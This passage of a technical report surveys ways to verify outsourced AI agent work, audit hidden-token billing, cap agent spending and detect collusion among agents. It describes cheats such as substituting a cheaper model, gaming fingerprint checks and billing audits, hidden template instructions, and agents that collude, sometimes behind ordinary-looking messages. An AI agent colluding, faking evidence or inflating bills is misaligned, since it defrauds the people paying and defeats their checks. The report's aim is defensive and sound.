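If C refuses to keep records, A can still test its service from outside by sending prompts and studying the replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes such an audit, which needs only the returned text. Text alone can reveal compression, but not reliably. In one of the paper's tests, a simple classifier of letter sequences distinguished compressed from uncompressed versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter version. A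 provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model, as *One Token Is Enough* warns. A passed test also shows only what C's service was running at that moment, which may not be what scored the contracts last week.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose A pays C and F to run the same million-step computation, gets two different results, and can't afford a third run. *Verde* (2025) describes *refereed delegation*, in which a referee can settle the dispute with little computation, as long as C or F is honest.

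1. C and F each record a hash of the program's state after every step. They started from the same state and ended in different ones.
2. The referee asks both for their hash at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first disagreement came later. If they differ, it came earlier.
3. The referee halves the remaining stretch and asks again. A million steps take about 20 rounds, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million.
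4. This leaves one step that C and F began in the same state and finished in different ones. The referee runs that step, and whoever reported the wrong result loses.

Inventing hashes doesn't help a cheating agent. Its record has to match the honest one at the start and differ at the end, so there is always at least one step before which the two records match and after which they differ, and the referee will find such a step.

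A single step of a large model can still take a lot of computing, so *Verde* narrows the dispute again, to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

The results have to match exactly, or two honest companies with different GPUs could end up in a dispute. *Verde* includes a library, RepOps, that produces identical results on different hardware. At publication it covered the Llama models and an older language model, DistilBERT. *Verde* reports a total overhead of less than tenfold, which includes having at least two workers do the whole job. That may be acceptable for a long training run, where restarting to settle a dispute is undesirable. It is excessive for C's job, because D can re-run the contract in question. The method also fails if C and F return the same wrong result, because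 no dispute reaches the referee.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A different model produces different activations even when it writes the same words. C could save all the activations as evidence, but they take up too much space. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the last layer alone produces 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens.

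The method in *TOPLOC* reduces the stored data to 258 bytes for each block of 32 tokens. For each block, the provider encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations from the last layer as the coefficients of a polynomial. Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding affects them least. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in one fast pass and compares its values with the stored ones.

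Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For the usual 16-bit format, the checker rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring how much honest runs vary.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 | Result |
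|---|---|---|
| The agreed model and prompt, on various GPUs and software | At most 28 | Accepted |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 | Rejected |
| A hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 | Rejected |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 | Rejected |
| A different model | At least 125 | Rejected |

There were no errors in either direction, but the hardware tests used only 400 prompts per model. That is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 0.7% for any one model, which is only slightly below the 0.9% limit in the earlier example.

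Ong and colleagues also list several cheats that the method could miss. The difference between 16-bit and 8-bit formats was so small that detecting it reliably may require identical hardware and software. Small changes to the prompt or the model are harder to detect than the ones they tested. Most seriously, C could write the text with a cheaper model, then run the named model over it once to produce genuine fingerprints.

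A dishonest client could also exploit the method by searching for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large, so that honest work fails the check.

### INTELLECT-2, an open training run

Prime Intellect, the company where most of the *TOPLOC* team worked, used the method in 2025 to train a model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. Anyone with a suitable GPU could join. Contributors' machines downloaded the current model and used it to attempt mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted central cluster trained the model on the results. The contributors did about four and a half times as much computing as the cluster.

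Before the cluster used a file of results, trusted validators could check it in several ways.

- They compared the fingerprints with their own run of the model. Producing the fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1%.
- They checked that each answer had either reached the maximum length or ended naturally, with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. Long answers use more computing, so contributors had a reason to cut them short.
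- They looked at how likely the model considered each token in the text. If a smaller model had written it, many tokens would have a probability close to zero. This check targets the main gap in *TOPLOC*.
- They recalculated which problems the contributor should have attempted. A formula based on its address and the training step fixed the selection, so nobody could choose only easy problems.
- They confirmed that the file was readable and that the numbers in it, such as the rewards for correct answers, fell within the permitted range.

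The validators checked a random selection of the work, usually within a minute. If a file failed, its contributor paid a penalty and had to leave the pool.

Jaghouar and colleagues explain why contributors might cheat and how the checks should stop them, but they don't report the number of rejected files, penalties or expulsions. INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that these checks are practical in a real project, but not how many cheats they catch. There may have been few to catch, since the acknowledgements list 18 contributors and at least one of them appears to be a member of the team.

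The check on rewards also looks weak. Contributors' machines ran the generated programs and reported the rewards. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, before an adjustment for length. A contributor could report 1 for a wrong answer and stay within the permitted range, and the published checks don't include recalculating the reward.

### Replacing the trusted checker

INTELLECT-2's contributors had to trust the validators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriLLM* that *TOPLOC* needs a trusted party to repeat the computation, which brings back the central authority that open networks are meant to avoid. If A checks C's work, C must likewise trust A, even though A saves money whenever it rejects that work.

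Their alternative draws the checkers at random from a pool of machines whose owners have put up deposits. Each checker repeats the computation and publishes a hash of its activations. After the hashes are published, a second random draw decides which values the checkers must reveal, so a checker that skipped the work has no values to reveal and loses its deposit. If the checkers vote against a worker, it can ask for a larger group of checkers. If the larger group overturns the verdict, the checkers who voted against the worker lose their deposits.

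This design replaces trust in one checker with trust that most checkers in the pool are honest. One owner could break that assumption by running enough machines under different names, although each machine would need its own deposit.

Wang and colleagues tested one model with 7 billion parameters. When an Apple computer and an Nvidia GPU both ran it honestly, 1,240 of 3,584 activations matched exactly. When the GPU ran a compressed version of the model, only 29 matched. They say checking takes about 1% as much computation as the original run, but their timings suggest more. For a request with 512 tokens of input and 128 of output, checking took 3.5% of the total time, including the time to record the result on a blockchain. Several checkers also do the same work in parallel, so together they use more computation than the timing suggests.

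### Proofs that avoid a second run

Some computations take far less work to check than to repeat. Much of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose C claims that *XY* = *Z*, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing *Z* takes about 69 billion multiplications, but A can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and check that *X*(*Yr*) = *Zr*, which takes about 50 million. A wrong *Z* will almost never pass if A picks the numbers in *r* from a large enough range.

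*Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) uses a related method, the sum-check protocol. C turns its claim into a statement about polynomials, and A sends C a random number in each round. At the end, A only has to check the polynomials at one random point, where two different polynomials almost never agree. C sends very little data, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the matrix size.

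Language models also round numbers and apply functions other than addition and multiplication, and these steps are harder to prove. Ong and colleagues warn that translating a model into a form suited to these proofs can lower its quality and rules out the fast software that providers normally use.

A *zero-knowledge proof* also hides information from the checker. In *NanoZK*, the provider proves the computation layer by layer without revealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so even a closed model can be checked. But C still sees A's contracts. A also needs a trustworthy hash of the named model's weights, probably from its developer, or the proof shows only that C used some fixed set of weights. If the auditor checks only some layers to save time, C must not know which ones in advance.

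The main obstacle is still the amount of computing that proofs need. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proving an answer takes several orders of magnitude more computing than running the model, and often takes hours. They also credit one recent system, DeepProve, with a speed-up of 54 to 158 times. Figures that Ong and colleagues give for zkLLM, a system from 2024, imply that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes roughly a quarter of an hour. They multiply this by the number of tokens to get 23 days for a 2,000-token answer, which is probably too pessimistic because a provider could prove the finished text in one pass. But even at a quarter of an hour per contract, proving C's job would take 300 hours.

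### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and sends its contracts encrypted. This is the only method described here that can also hide the contracts from C.

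The processor does the ordinary calculation once, so this adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof, but A has to trust the manufacturer. Wang and colleagues also point out that attackers have found ways to extract secrets from such processors, for example by measuring how long operations take.

The hash must cover everything that affects the output. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites an attack that hides instructions in the template that formats each conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A hash of the weights alone would not reveal the attack.

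### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra work | What A has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate and vote | Other workers repeat the whole job | Most workers are honest and independent | Honest answers can differ |
| Sampled re-runs | The checker repeats part of the job | The checker | Needs a copy of the model, and can miss rare cheating |
| Refereed delegation | A second worker repeats the whole job, and the referee runs one operation | At least one worker is honest | Results must match exactly |
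| *TOPLOC* | About 1% for the provider, plus one fast pass by the checker | The checker | A cheap model can write the text |
| *VeriLLM* | Several checkers each make a fast pass | Most checkers in the pool are honest | One owner may control many checkers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes to hours per answer for the provider | The mathematics and the published hash of the weights | Cost |
| Attested hardware | Relatively little, but needs special processors | The manufacturer | Flaws in the processor, or a hash that leaves something out |

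If the named model can be downloaded, sampled re-runs with *DiFR* or *TOPLOC* are the most practical way to check C's job. A already has the contracts, so it can do this without showing the contracts to anyone else. If C objects to A judging the work, they can agree on a checker in advance.

### A correct run of the wrong program

C could pass all these checks and still deliver useless scores. The checks cover the model, its input and its output, but C's agent chooses the input. The named model would score an incomplete contract if C's agent left out the amendments, or fake clauses if B's agent had invented them. C's agent could also run the named model as agreed and then replace its score. A can prevent that by requiring the delivered score to appear in the output that D checks. A can also approve the prompt before C starts.

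INTELLECT-2 had a similar problem without any sign of cheating. One of its two aims was to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a requested length, but the training runs were too short for the model to learn this reliably. The model's score on a test of following instructions also fell from 83.4 to 81.5, probably because the training covered only mathematics and programming. The validators could confirm that contributors had run the right model on the right problems, but not that those problems would teach it what the team wanted. Similarly, to find out whether the named model judges supplier risk well, A would have to test it on old contracts where A knows what later happened to the supplier.

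## Checking bills and limiting the use of shared resources

C may run the named model on the right contracts and still send A the wrong bill, because C charges by the token and A has only C's own count of the tokens used. A can also pay for tokens that C used but didn't need, including some that C used because of another party's tool. When several agents share one allowance, any of them can use up what the others need without billing anybody.

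### Tokens that A pays for and can't see

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Providers often hide the working but charge for it at the same rate as the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind *VeriLLM*) reproduces the record of one call to OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved a short problem about a ship's speed. Of the 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the user could read about a ninth of the output they were billed for. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that four OpenAI models of that time produced between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every visible one.

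*Token inflation* means raising the number of hidden tokens on the bill without improving the answer. The provider may report a false number, add filler to the reasoning, or instruct the model to think at needless length. In the last case, the model did generate every token on the bill.

*Call inflation* is the equivalent for services that run several agents or tools internally. The provider makes needless calls to models and tools, lets its agents exchange wordy messages, or bills for calls that never happened. For example, C's agent could score a contract by asking the model twelve small questions instead of one. If each question includes the whole 20,000-token contract, A pays for 240,000 input tokens, and the score may be no better.

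Providers have legitimate reasons to hide a model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues note that it is long and messy, and that competitors could use it to copy the model. If C rents its model from such a provider, C can't see the reasoning either. The provider could then overcharge C, which passes the charge on in good faith, or C could add tokens to a correct bill. To tell which happened, A needs the provider's own usage record for each call, preferably straight from the provider.

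### Two audits of hidden tokens

CoIn (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an audit that requires the provider's help. The provider splits the hidden reasoning into blocks and turns every token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It hashes the embeddings, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and sends that final hash to the auditor. This commits the provider to a fixed set of tokens. The auditor then requests a few tokens at random and checks that they belong to the set.

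A provider could still pass this check with a set full of filler tokens. CoIn therefore uses small neural networks to assess whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

CoIn's better version caught 94.7% of inflated bills on average when there were three fake tokens for every genuine one, but about 40% when fakes made up only 10%. It can also accuse honest providers. The network that compares reasoning with answers wrongly marked about 12% of genuine blocks as suspect, probably because real reasoning includes dead ends. The full audit checks more blocks before reaching a verdict, but a provider that fails has to reveal its original reasoning to clear itself.

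Wang and colleagues' system, PALACE, checks the bill for a call without seeing the call's hidden reasoning. The provider releases a set of examples, each with a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. The auditor trains a small language model on them to estimate the length of the reasoning from the prompt and answer alone, then compares the model's estimate with the bill.

The estimates are rough. They came within 33% of the true count in 34% to 88% of cases, depending on the subject and the small model used. Some errors cancel out over many calls. With one of the better models, the estimated total for a whole test set was off by about 6% to 14%. PALACE should therefore work better on C's total for 1,200 contracts than on its charge for contract 417. Even on the total, A could hardly tell a provider that always adds 10% from an honest one.

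### The provider supplies the evidence

Both audits did fairly well against the kinds of inflation they were designed to catch. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested them in *Token Inflation* against a simulated provider that knew how the audits worked. They also tested a statistical audit for cases where the user can read all the reasoning. This audit compares each reported token count with an expected one and adds up the evidence over many requests. Counting is not straightforward even when all the text is visible, because a model can split the same text into tokens in more than one way.

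| Audit | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open | Inflation the audit missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The submitted reasoning is plausible | Whether the model wrote it for this request | 537% to 1,469% on average, depending on the method |
| PALACE | The count is normal for such a prompt and answer | Whether the count is right | Up to 247% on average, on selected answers |
| Statistical audit | The counts look normal taken together | Whether each count is right | 50.85% over 1,000 requests |

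At the top of CoIn's range, an honest charge of $100 for reasoning becomes about $1,569. The PALACE figure is how far the provider could raise the auditor's estimate, assuming the provider supplies the training examples, as it does in PALACE's design. Hoque and colleagues' experiments show what a dishonest provider could do undetected, but the researchers don't claim to have caught a real provider doing it.

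All three audits fail because none of them counts the tokens the model generated. Each checks something that usually goes with an honest count, such as plausible reasoning, using material the provider produces. A provider that knows the method can also run the audit itself before sending the bill. Better scoring would make cheating harder, but a false report that looks normal will pass as long as all the evidence comes from the provider.

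Keeping part of the audit secret helps catch fabricated reasoning. When the auditor chose its scoring model only after the provider had committed to its reasoning, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to 28% or less. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable count needs evidence the provider doesn't control. Protected hardware like that described in the last section could count tokens and sign a receipt. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to run the model, because otherwise the provider could feed it text that the model never wrote. Hoque and colleagues didn't build such a system.

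A has simpler options because the agreement can name an open model. It can require C to deliver the full reasoning with each score and to bill by a named public program's token count for that text, which avoids disputes over how to split the text into tokens. D can then re-run a sample to confirm that the model wrote it. But if C's prompt told the model to reason at great length, the wasted tokens will pass this check. A can limit the overcharge by approving the prompt, or by paying a fixed price per contract so that the token count doesn't affect the bill.

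### When a tool makes every later call more expensive

A language model does not retain information between calls, so the harness around it usually sends the earlier conversation, including tool outputs, with each new call. If a tool returns 10,000 tokens of padding, the agent's owner pays for them again on every later call until the harness removes them.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a tool pads its replies to an agent. The tool's owner can do this without a password or access to the victim's machine, as long as the agent already uses the tool. The padded reply can be on topic and in the right format, so a filter for malicious instructions may not flag it.

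They measure the damage with the *cost amplification factor*, which is the job's total input tokens divided by the input tokens in its first call. Suppose B's agent makes a first call of 2,000 tokens, then nine more that each carry the same 2,000 plus 10,000 returned by a tool. The ten calls use 20,000 + 90,000 = 110,000 tokens, so the factor is 110,000 / 2,000 = 55. If the tool instead adds a new 10,000 tokens each time and the harness keeps them all, the last call carries 90,000 extra tokens, the total is 470,000 and the factor is 235. In this second case, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the extra tokens.

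The factor needs careful interpretation because honest work raises it too. Ten calls of 2,000 tokens each, with no padding, give a factor of 10. The factor also depends heavily on the size of the first call. Zhang and colleagues measured factors as high as 14,293 over 243 runs with six families of models, but this is partly because they opened their sessions with requests of only 2 to 10 tokens.

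The sums of money were smaller but still far above normal. In the 69 attacked sessions that could be priced, the median cost was about $0.72 and the highest was $3.40, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. The extra expense is a nuisance on one job but serious for a company whose agents run thousands of jobs a day.

The job can still be done correctly. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model under a similar attack completed 96.2% of its tasks correctly, against 98.1% normally, while costs across the paper's tests rose by as much as 658 times. D could therefore approve every record without noticing the waste, which appears only in the usage figures.

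In A's job, the party that causes a cost may not be the one that pays it. If B's agent pads its records, C's model has to read the padding, and C bills A for the reading. B loses almost nothing by being wordy and C earns more from it, so neither has a reason to fix the problem, even if they haven't colluded.

### Limits that apply before the next call

Deleting old tool results saves money, but the agent may need them later. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on two providers' models: keeping everything, deleting earlier results, and replacing them with short summaries of the facts, which ordinary software writes without another model call. Keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents succeeded 2 times out of 12 with each provider when those results were deleted, and 10 and 11 times out of 12 when they were summarised.

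Summaries limit how much each call carries, but not how many calls the agent makes. Zhang and colleagues therefore add four limits, which the harness checks before it sends anything back to the model:

- the number of tokens in one call and in the whole session
- how fast the input grows from one call to the next
- the number of tool calls, in total and in a row
- the money spent so far

Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three levels of strictness. This test replayed old sessions, so the attacker couldn't react to being stopped. In a live test, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions before the next model call, and the provider's own size limit had already ended the other two.

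The limits also interrupted legitimate work. The growth limit raised only 2 false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs, but a limit of five tool calls in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers applied the five-call limit only if the input was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of those jobs, and the full set of limits still stopped every recorded attack.

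With a fixed spending cap of $0.10, agents finished 13 of 24 longer tasks. They finished 22 with a flexible budget that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones. The harness checked the milestones itself and ignored the agent's claims of progress, so a padded tool result couldn't unlock the extra money. However, the flexible budget allowed up to 60% more spending, and nobody tested a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have done as well on these honest tasks.

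Few published tools have any such protection. Of 3,830 public code repositories for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, 71 showed a sign of at least one of the four kinds of limit, and none showed all four. These counts don't show how many agents are protected, because an agent's owner can apply the limits in its own harness even if the tool has none.

### One budget per subtask

A limit does little if an agent can get a new budget by failing and starting again. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that fixes the list of subtasks before the job starts and gives each subtask a single budget, which must also cover retries, restarts and new plans. The system counts a subtask as finished only after confirming the result in the business's own records, for example by checking whether a refund went through.

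Every model call passes through one gateway, which reserves the most the call could use and returns the unused part afterwards. A limit that only adds up past usage can't stop a call from exceeding it, because the call's usage is counted only after it has run.

When a subtask runs out of money or gets stuck in a loop, the system freezes it and may try to rescue it with money from a separate reserve. All the subtasks share this reserve, and nothing refills it, because otherwise an attacker could cause failures on purpose to release more money.

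Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the controls. The table shows results for a Qwen model, with each attack at its strongest.

| Condition | Tokens per task without controls | With controls | Tasks completed without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Three points higher than with controls | Three points lower than without |
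| Padding that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The controls added almost no overhead when there was no attack, and they cut token use by 76.9% when a tool returned one enormous result. Against padding that stayed in the conversation, they saved 22.5% of the tokens, but the agent finished fewer tasks. An attacker that can't run up the bill can still stop the job by using up the budget. Across all attack strengths, agents with the reserve completed 55% to 64% of tasks, depending on the kind of attack, and agents without it completed 21% to 31%.

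Chen and colleagues treat the extra cost as harm even if the agent finishes its task. They assume that one trusted operator runs the gateway and that the model provider's usage records can be verified. A could run such a gateway for its own agent and tools, but it can't force C's calls through the gateway. If a provider inflates its counts, the gateway will enforce the budget using false numbers.

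### Overusing a shared pool

Suppose A gives the agents of B, C, D and E a joint allowance of model credits, and promises to pay B, C, D and E equal shares of whatever is left. B's agent can spend $1 from the pool to save B $0.50 of its own work. B's share of the remainder falls by $0.25, so B is $0.25 better off, while the other three lose $0.75 between them. Each of the four has the same incentive, so the pool runs out early even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

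A's document store has the same weakness if it can serve only a limited number of pages an hour. E's agent might download every contract five times because that is easier than keeping copies, and D's agent would then have to wait.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test how language models handle such a problem. In one version, five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but the stock collapses if fewer than five tons are left. If each agent takes 10 tons, the lake recovers fully every month. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and is gone in the third.

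All but the strongest models of the time failed to keep the resource going, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did worse when they couldn't talk to each other, and better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These results are too old to show how often current agents would fail. The lake also differs from a pool of credits, which A can refill every month however little is left. Overuse of credits causes a shortage until the next refill, but doesn't reduce later refills.

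A doesn't have to rely on the agents' restraint, because it controls the pool and can log every request. It has four main ways to limit use.

A *quota* gives each user a maximum. It is easy to explain and enforce, but C has to wait even when D isn't using all of its share. A should set quotas per company, because otherwise B could register three agents and collect three quotas.

*Pricing* means charging each user for what it takes. An agent that can save $0.50 by using $1 of a shared resource will stop doing so if its owner has to pay the dollar. Unlike a quota, a price lets the user with the most valuable work take more. Pricing has no effect if B can claim the charge back from A as an expense.

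*Rationing* decides who goes first when there isn't enough of a resource for everyone, either in turn or by deadline. It restricts nobody when demand is low. But if A gives priority to urgent requests, every agent has a reason to call its requests urgent.

An *automatic cut-off* stops use once it reaches a set level. This protects A from a runaway agent when no person is watching. Each company needs its own cut-off, because if one covers the whole pool, E's agent can trigger it and lock out D.

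Elinor Ostrom, an economist and political scientist, studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that those that lasted tended to meet eight conditions. It was clear who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and the users could help to change them. The users watched each other or employed monitors who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated violations, and there was a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities respected the users' right to organise, and large systems were made up of smaller ones.

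Some of this is easier with agents than with fishermen, because a login controls who may use the pool and a complete log replaces the patrols. A small first penalty could be slower service, which does little harm if the overuse was a mistake. Letting B and C comment on the quotas also helps, since they know how much their agents need. But the users Ostrom studied expected to live beside each other for decades, and expected their children to do the same. B and E may never work together after this job, so A needs limits that hold even if no one cares about the future of the pool.

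### A budget for A's job

A first has to find out what honest work costs, so it has D run the named model on 50 of the contracts. Suppose a typical contract takes 20,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each contract costs $0.04 + $0.03 = $0.07, and all 1,200 cost $84. D should run the trial because C could pad its own to justify a higher price.

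A then chooses between a fixed price and a metered one. At a fixed $0.08 per contract, A pays $96 whatever C's token count, and C bears the cost of any waste. But C also keeps the money it saves by using fewer tokens, so it has more reason to shorten the reasoning or substitute a cheaper model, and A has to rely on the checks in the previous section. C may also refuse unusually long contracts. A price per page would be fairer to C, and both sides can count pages.

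Metered billing suits work whose length nobody can predict, such as investigating a supplier's lawsuits, but it needs caps. The table shows the caps A might set if it kept C on metered billing, along with a limit on B's subcontracting.

| Limit | Setting | What it prevents | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | 8,000 tokens of output | Endless reasoning | Hard contracts. If 2 of D's 50 needed more, expect about 48 of the 1,200 |
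| Per contract | $0.25 | Needless extra calls, and padding sent again and again | Contracts with many long amendments |
| Per job | $105, which is 25% above the estimate | Losses that get past the other limits | Good work at the end of the job, if the trial contracts were shorter than average |
| Subcontracting | One level, from B to E only | Chains that A can't follow or control | E passing a contract in Hungarian to an agent that reads it |

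The job cap is necessary because the smaller caps add up to far more than A expects to pay. At $0.25 each, 1,200 contracts would cost $300.

The limit on subcontracting has to cover the number of agents as well as the depth. If every agent may pass work to three others, four levels of subcontracting bring in 120 agents (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). At every level, a subcontractor's budget should come out of the budget of the agent that hired it. B can then divide its $600 as it likes without increasing A's bill. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which parties further down the chain may tighten a limit but never loosen it.

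If A's own agent enforces the caps through a gateway that reserves money in advance, the gateway will also refuse some calls that would have fitted within the budget. With the 8,000-token cap, a typical call could cost up to $0.12, so the gateway blocks it when only $0.10 is left, even though it would probably have cost $0.07. A small reserve for the end of the job solves this.

An agent that reaches a cap should stop, hand over what it has finished and ask for more. A can release extra money in steps based on accepted work rather than the agent's progress reports, for example $10 for each further 100 records that pass A's acceptance program.

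## Detecting collusion

The checks described so far work best when the other agents act separately, and collusion can defeat them. Collusion in shared work takes three main forms.

A worker can collude with its checker. For example, D might approve B's gaps in return for a share of B's fee. Only two parties have to keep the secret, and A has no reason to look further once D has approved them.

Two workers can return the same wrong answer. If A pays C and F to score the same contracts and compares the results, C and F can both skip the work and submit one agreed list of scores, so that A sees perfect agreement.

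Workers can also steer good tasks to each other. Suppose B can choose among several subcontractors. It sends the short, easy contracts to E in return for a favour on E's next job, and leaves the long ones to a stranger. Every record may be correct, so checking the records for errors would not expose the arrangement. The stranger loses money, and so does A if E charges more than others would have.

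### Agreement that isn't collusion

C and F may honestly give a contract the same wrong score because they run the same model or similar ones. A can test this explanation by giving the contract to a fresh agent that uses the same model and has no connection to C or F. If the fresh agent makes the same mistake, the model is enough to explain the match. If C and F both cite a clause that doesn't exist and the fresh agent never does, A should look for another cause, which could still be innocent, such as a faulty file that both received.

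Cooperation can also look like collusion, because B and E have to exchange messages to share out the contracts. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion by three conditions. The members of a group have communicated, directly or through others, each of them takes an action that harms somebody outside the group, and they would not have taken it without the communication. The last condition excludes two agents that happen to cheat independently, but testing it means repeating the job without the messages. The paper therefore uses a weaker version in which the communication and the harmful actions only have to occur together.

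Under this definition, an outside party such as the operator decides which actions count as harmful, so A's agreement with B needs to specify them in advance. B is cooperating with E when it sends E Hungarian contracts because E's agent reads Hungarian, but not when it sends E the easy contracts even though the agreement requires B to choose the lowest bid.

### How colluders defeat duplicate checks

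Suppose A draws two workers at random from a large pool and accepts a result if both return it. If 20% of the pool belongs to one colluding group, both workers are colluders 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If A draws three workers and accepts the majority's answer, the group can decide the result when at least two of the three are colluders, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time.

The pair is safer only if A accepts having no answer in the 32% of cases where one worker is a colluder and the other is honest. If A draws a third worker to settle those cases, the group's chance of winning goes back up to 10.4%.

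Sybil identities make this much worse. If colluders hold 20 of the 100 names in a pool, they need to add only 60 more to hold half of the enlarged pool.

| Colluders' share of the pool | Both of two | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 36% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

More voters help A while the group holds less than half the pool, and help the group once it holds more.

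The table assumes that colluders always cheat, which would be risky for them at a 20% share. If A drew a new pair for each of its 1,200 contracts, about 48 false results would get through, but about 384 pairs would disagree, and the same names would keep appearing among them. A careful group would cheat only when it knew that both workers were its own.

### Choosing workers and checkers

Random assignment therefore has to be secret too. If C can suggest who repeats its work, it will suggest a partner, and the chance that a partner repeats the work rises from 4% to 100%. A should draw the second worker itself and keep both names private until both results are in. Each worker can send a hash of its result before either result is revealed, so that neither can copy the other. Members of a group can still collude if they tell each other about every task they receive and notice when two of them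 have the same contract.

A can also hide from D whose work D is checking. A removes the names from the records and puts them all in one format, so that B can't use, say, an unusual date style to show D which records are its own. This fails if B has already told D what it delivered.

Drawing by company instead of by identity removes most of the advantage of extra identities. Suppose a pool contains 20 companies, and one of them controls half the identities. Two identities drawn at random both belong to that company 25% of the time. If A first draws two different companies and then one agent from each, the company never fills both places. Separate companies can still collude. If four of the 20 collude, they fill both places 3.2% of the time, and at least two of three places 8.8% of the time. An owner of several shell companies can also get around this rule.

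Requiring different models helps against shared mistakes but does little against collusion, since C and F can agree on a false score whatever models they use. It also makes honest answers differ more often, which creates more disputes to settle. A will gain little from any of these methods in a specialised market with only three qualified suppliers.

### Measuring collusion against a known best outcome

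To find out how collusion looks in practice, researchers need a task where they can measure the damage. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use cooperative tasks whose best outcome is known, in three environments:

- In ticket allocation, each agent claims one software task or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed. It falls with the cost of doing them and with every duplicate claim.
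- In the hospital environment, agents for different departments schedule patients, while an agent called the provisioner moves scarce supplies around.
- In meeting scheduling, agents choose time slots for people whose calendars are partly private.

The agents talk for several rounds and then commit to their choices. The researchers know the best possible score from the rules or find it by trying every combination of choices. The team's *regret* is the best possible score minus the team's score. An individual agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders.

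Suppose the best allocation of tickets scores 20 points and the team scores 16, for a regret of 4. Each of two suspects could have earned 0.5 more with a different ticket, and each of the others could have earned 2.5 more. The coalition advantage is the difference, 2, so the suspects ended up closer to their best choices than the others did. A could measure the steering of good tasks this way if it knew everybody's costs.

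Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Comparing the messages with the actions distinguishes three kinds of collusion.

| Kind | Messages | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Contain a plan to favour the group | Favour the group |
| Hidden | Look ordinary | Favour the group |
| Attempted | Contain a plan to favour the group | Don't favour the group |

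In the main experiment, two agents in each team had a private channel. In one version, they had the same cooperative instructions as the other agents. In another, their instructions were to maximise their joint reward. Across 19 models, the researchers compared both versions with teams that had only a public channel.

| Change after adding the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
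|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score of the messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

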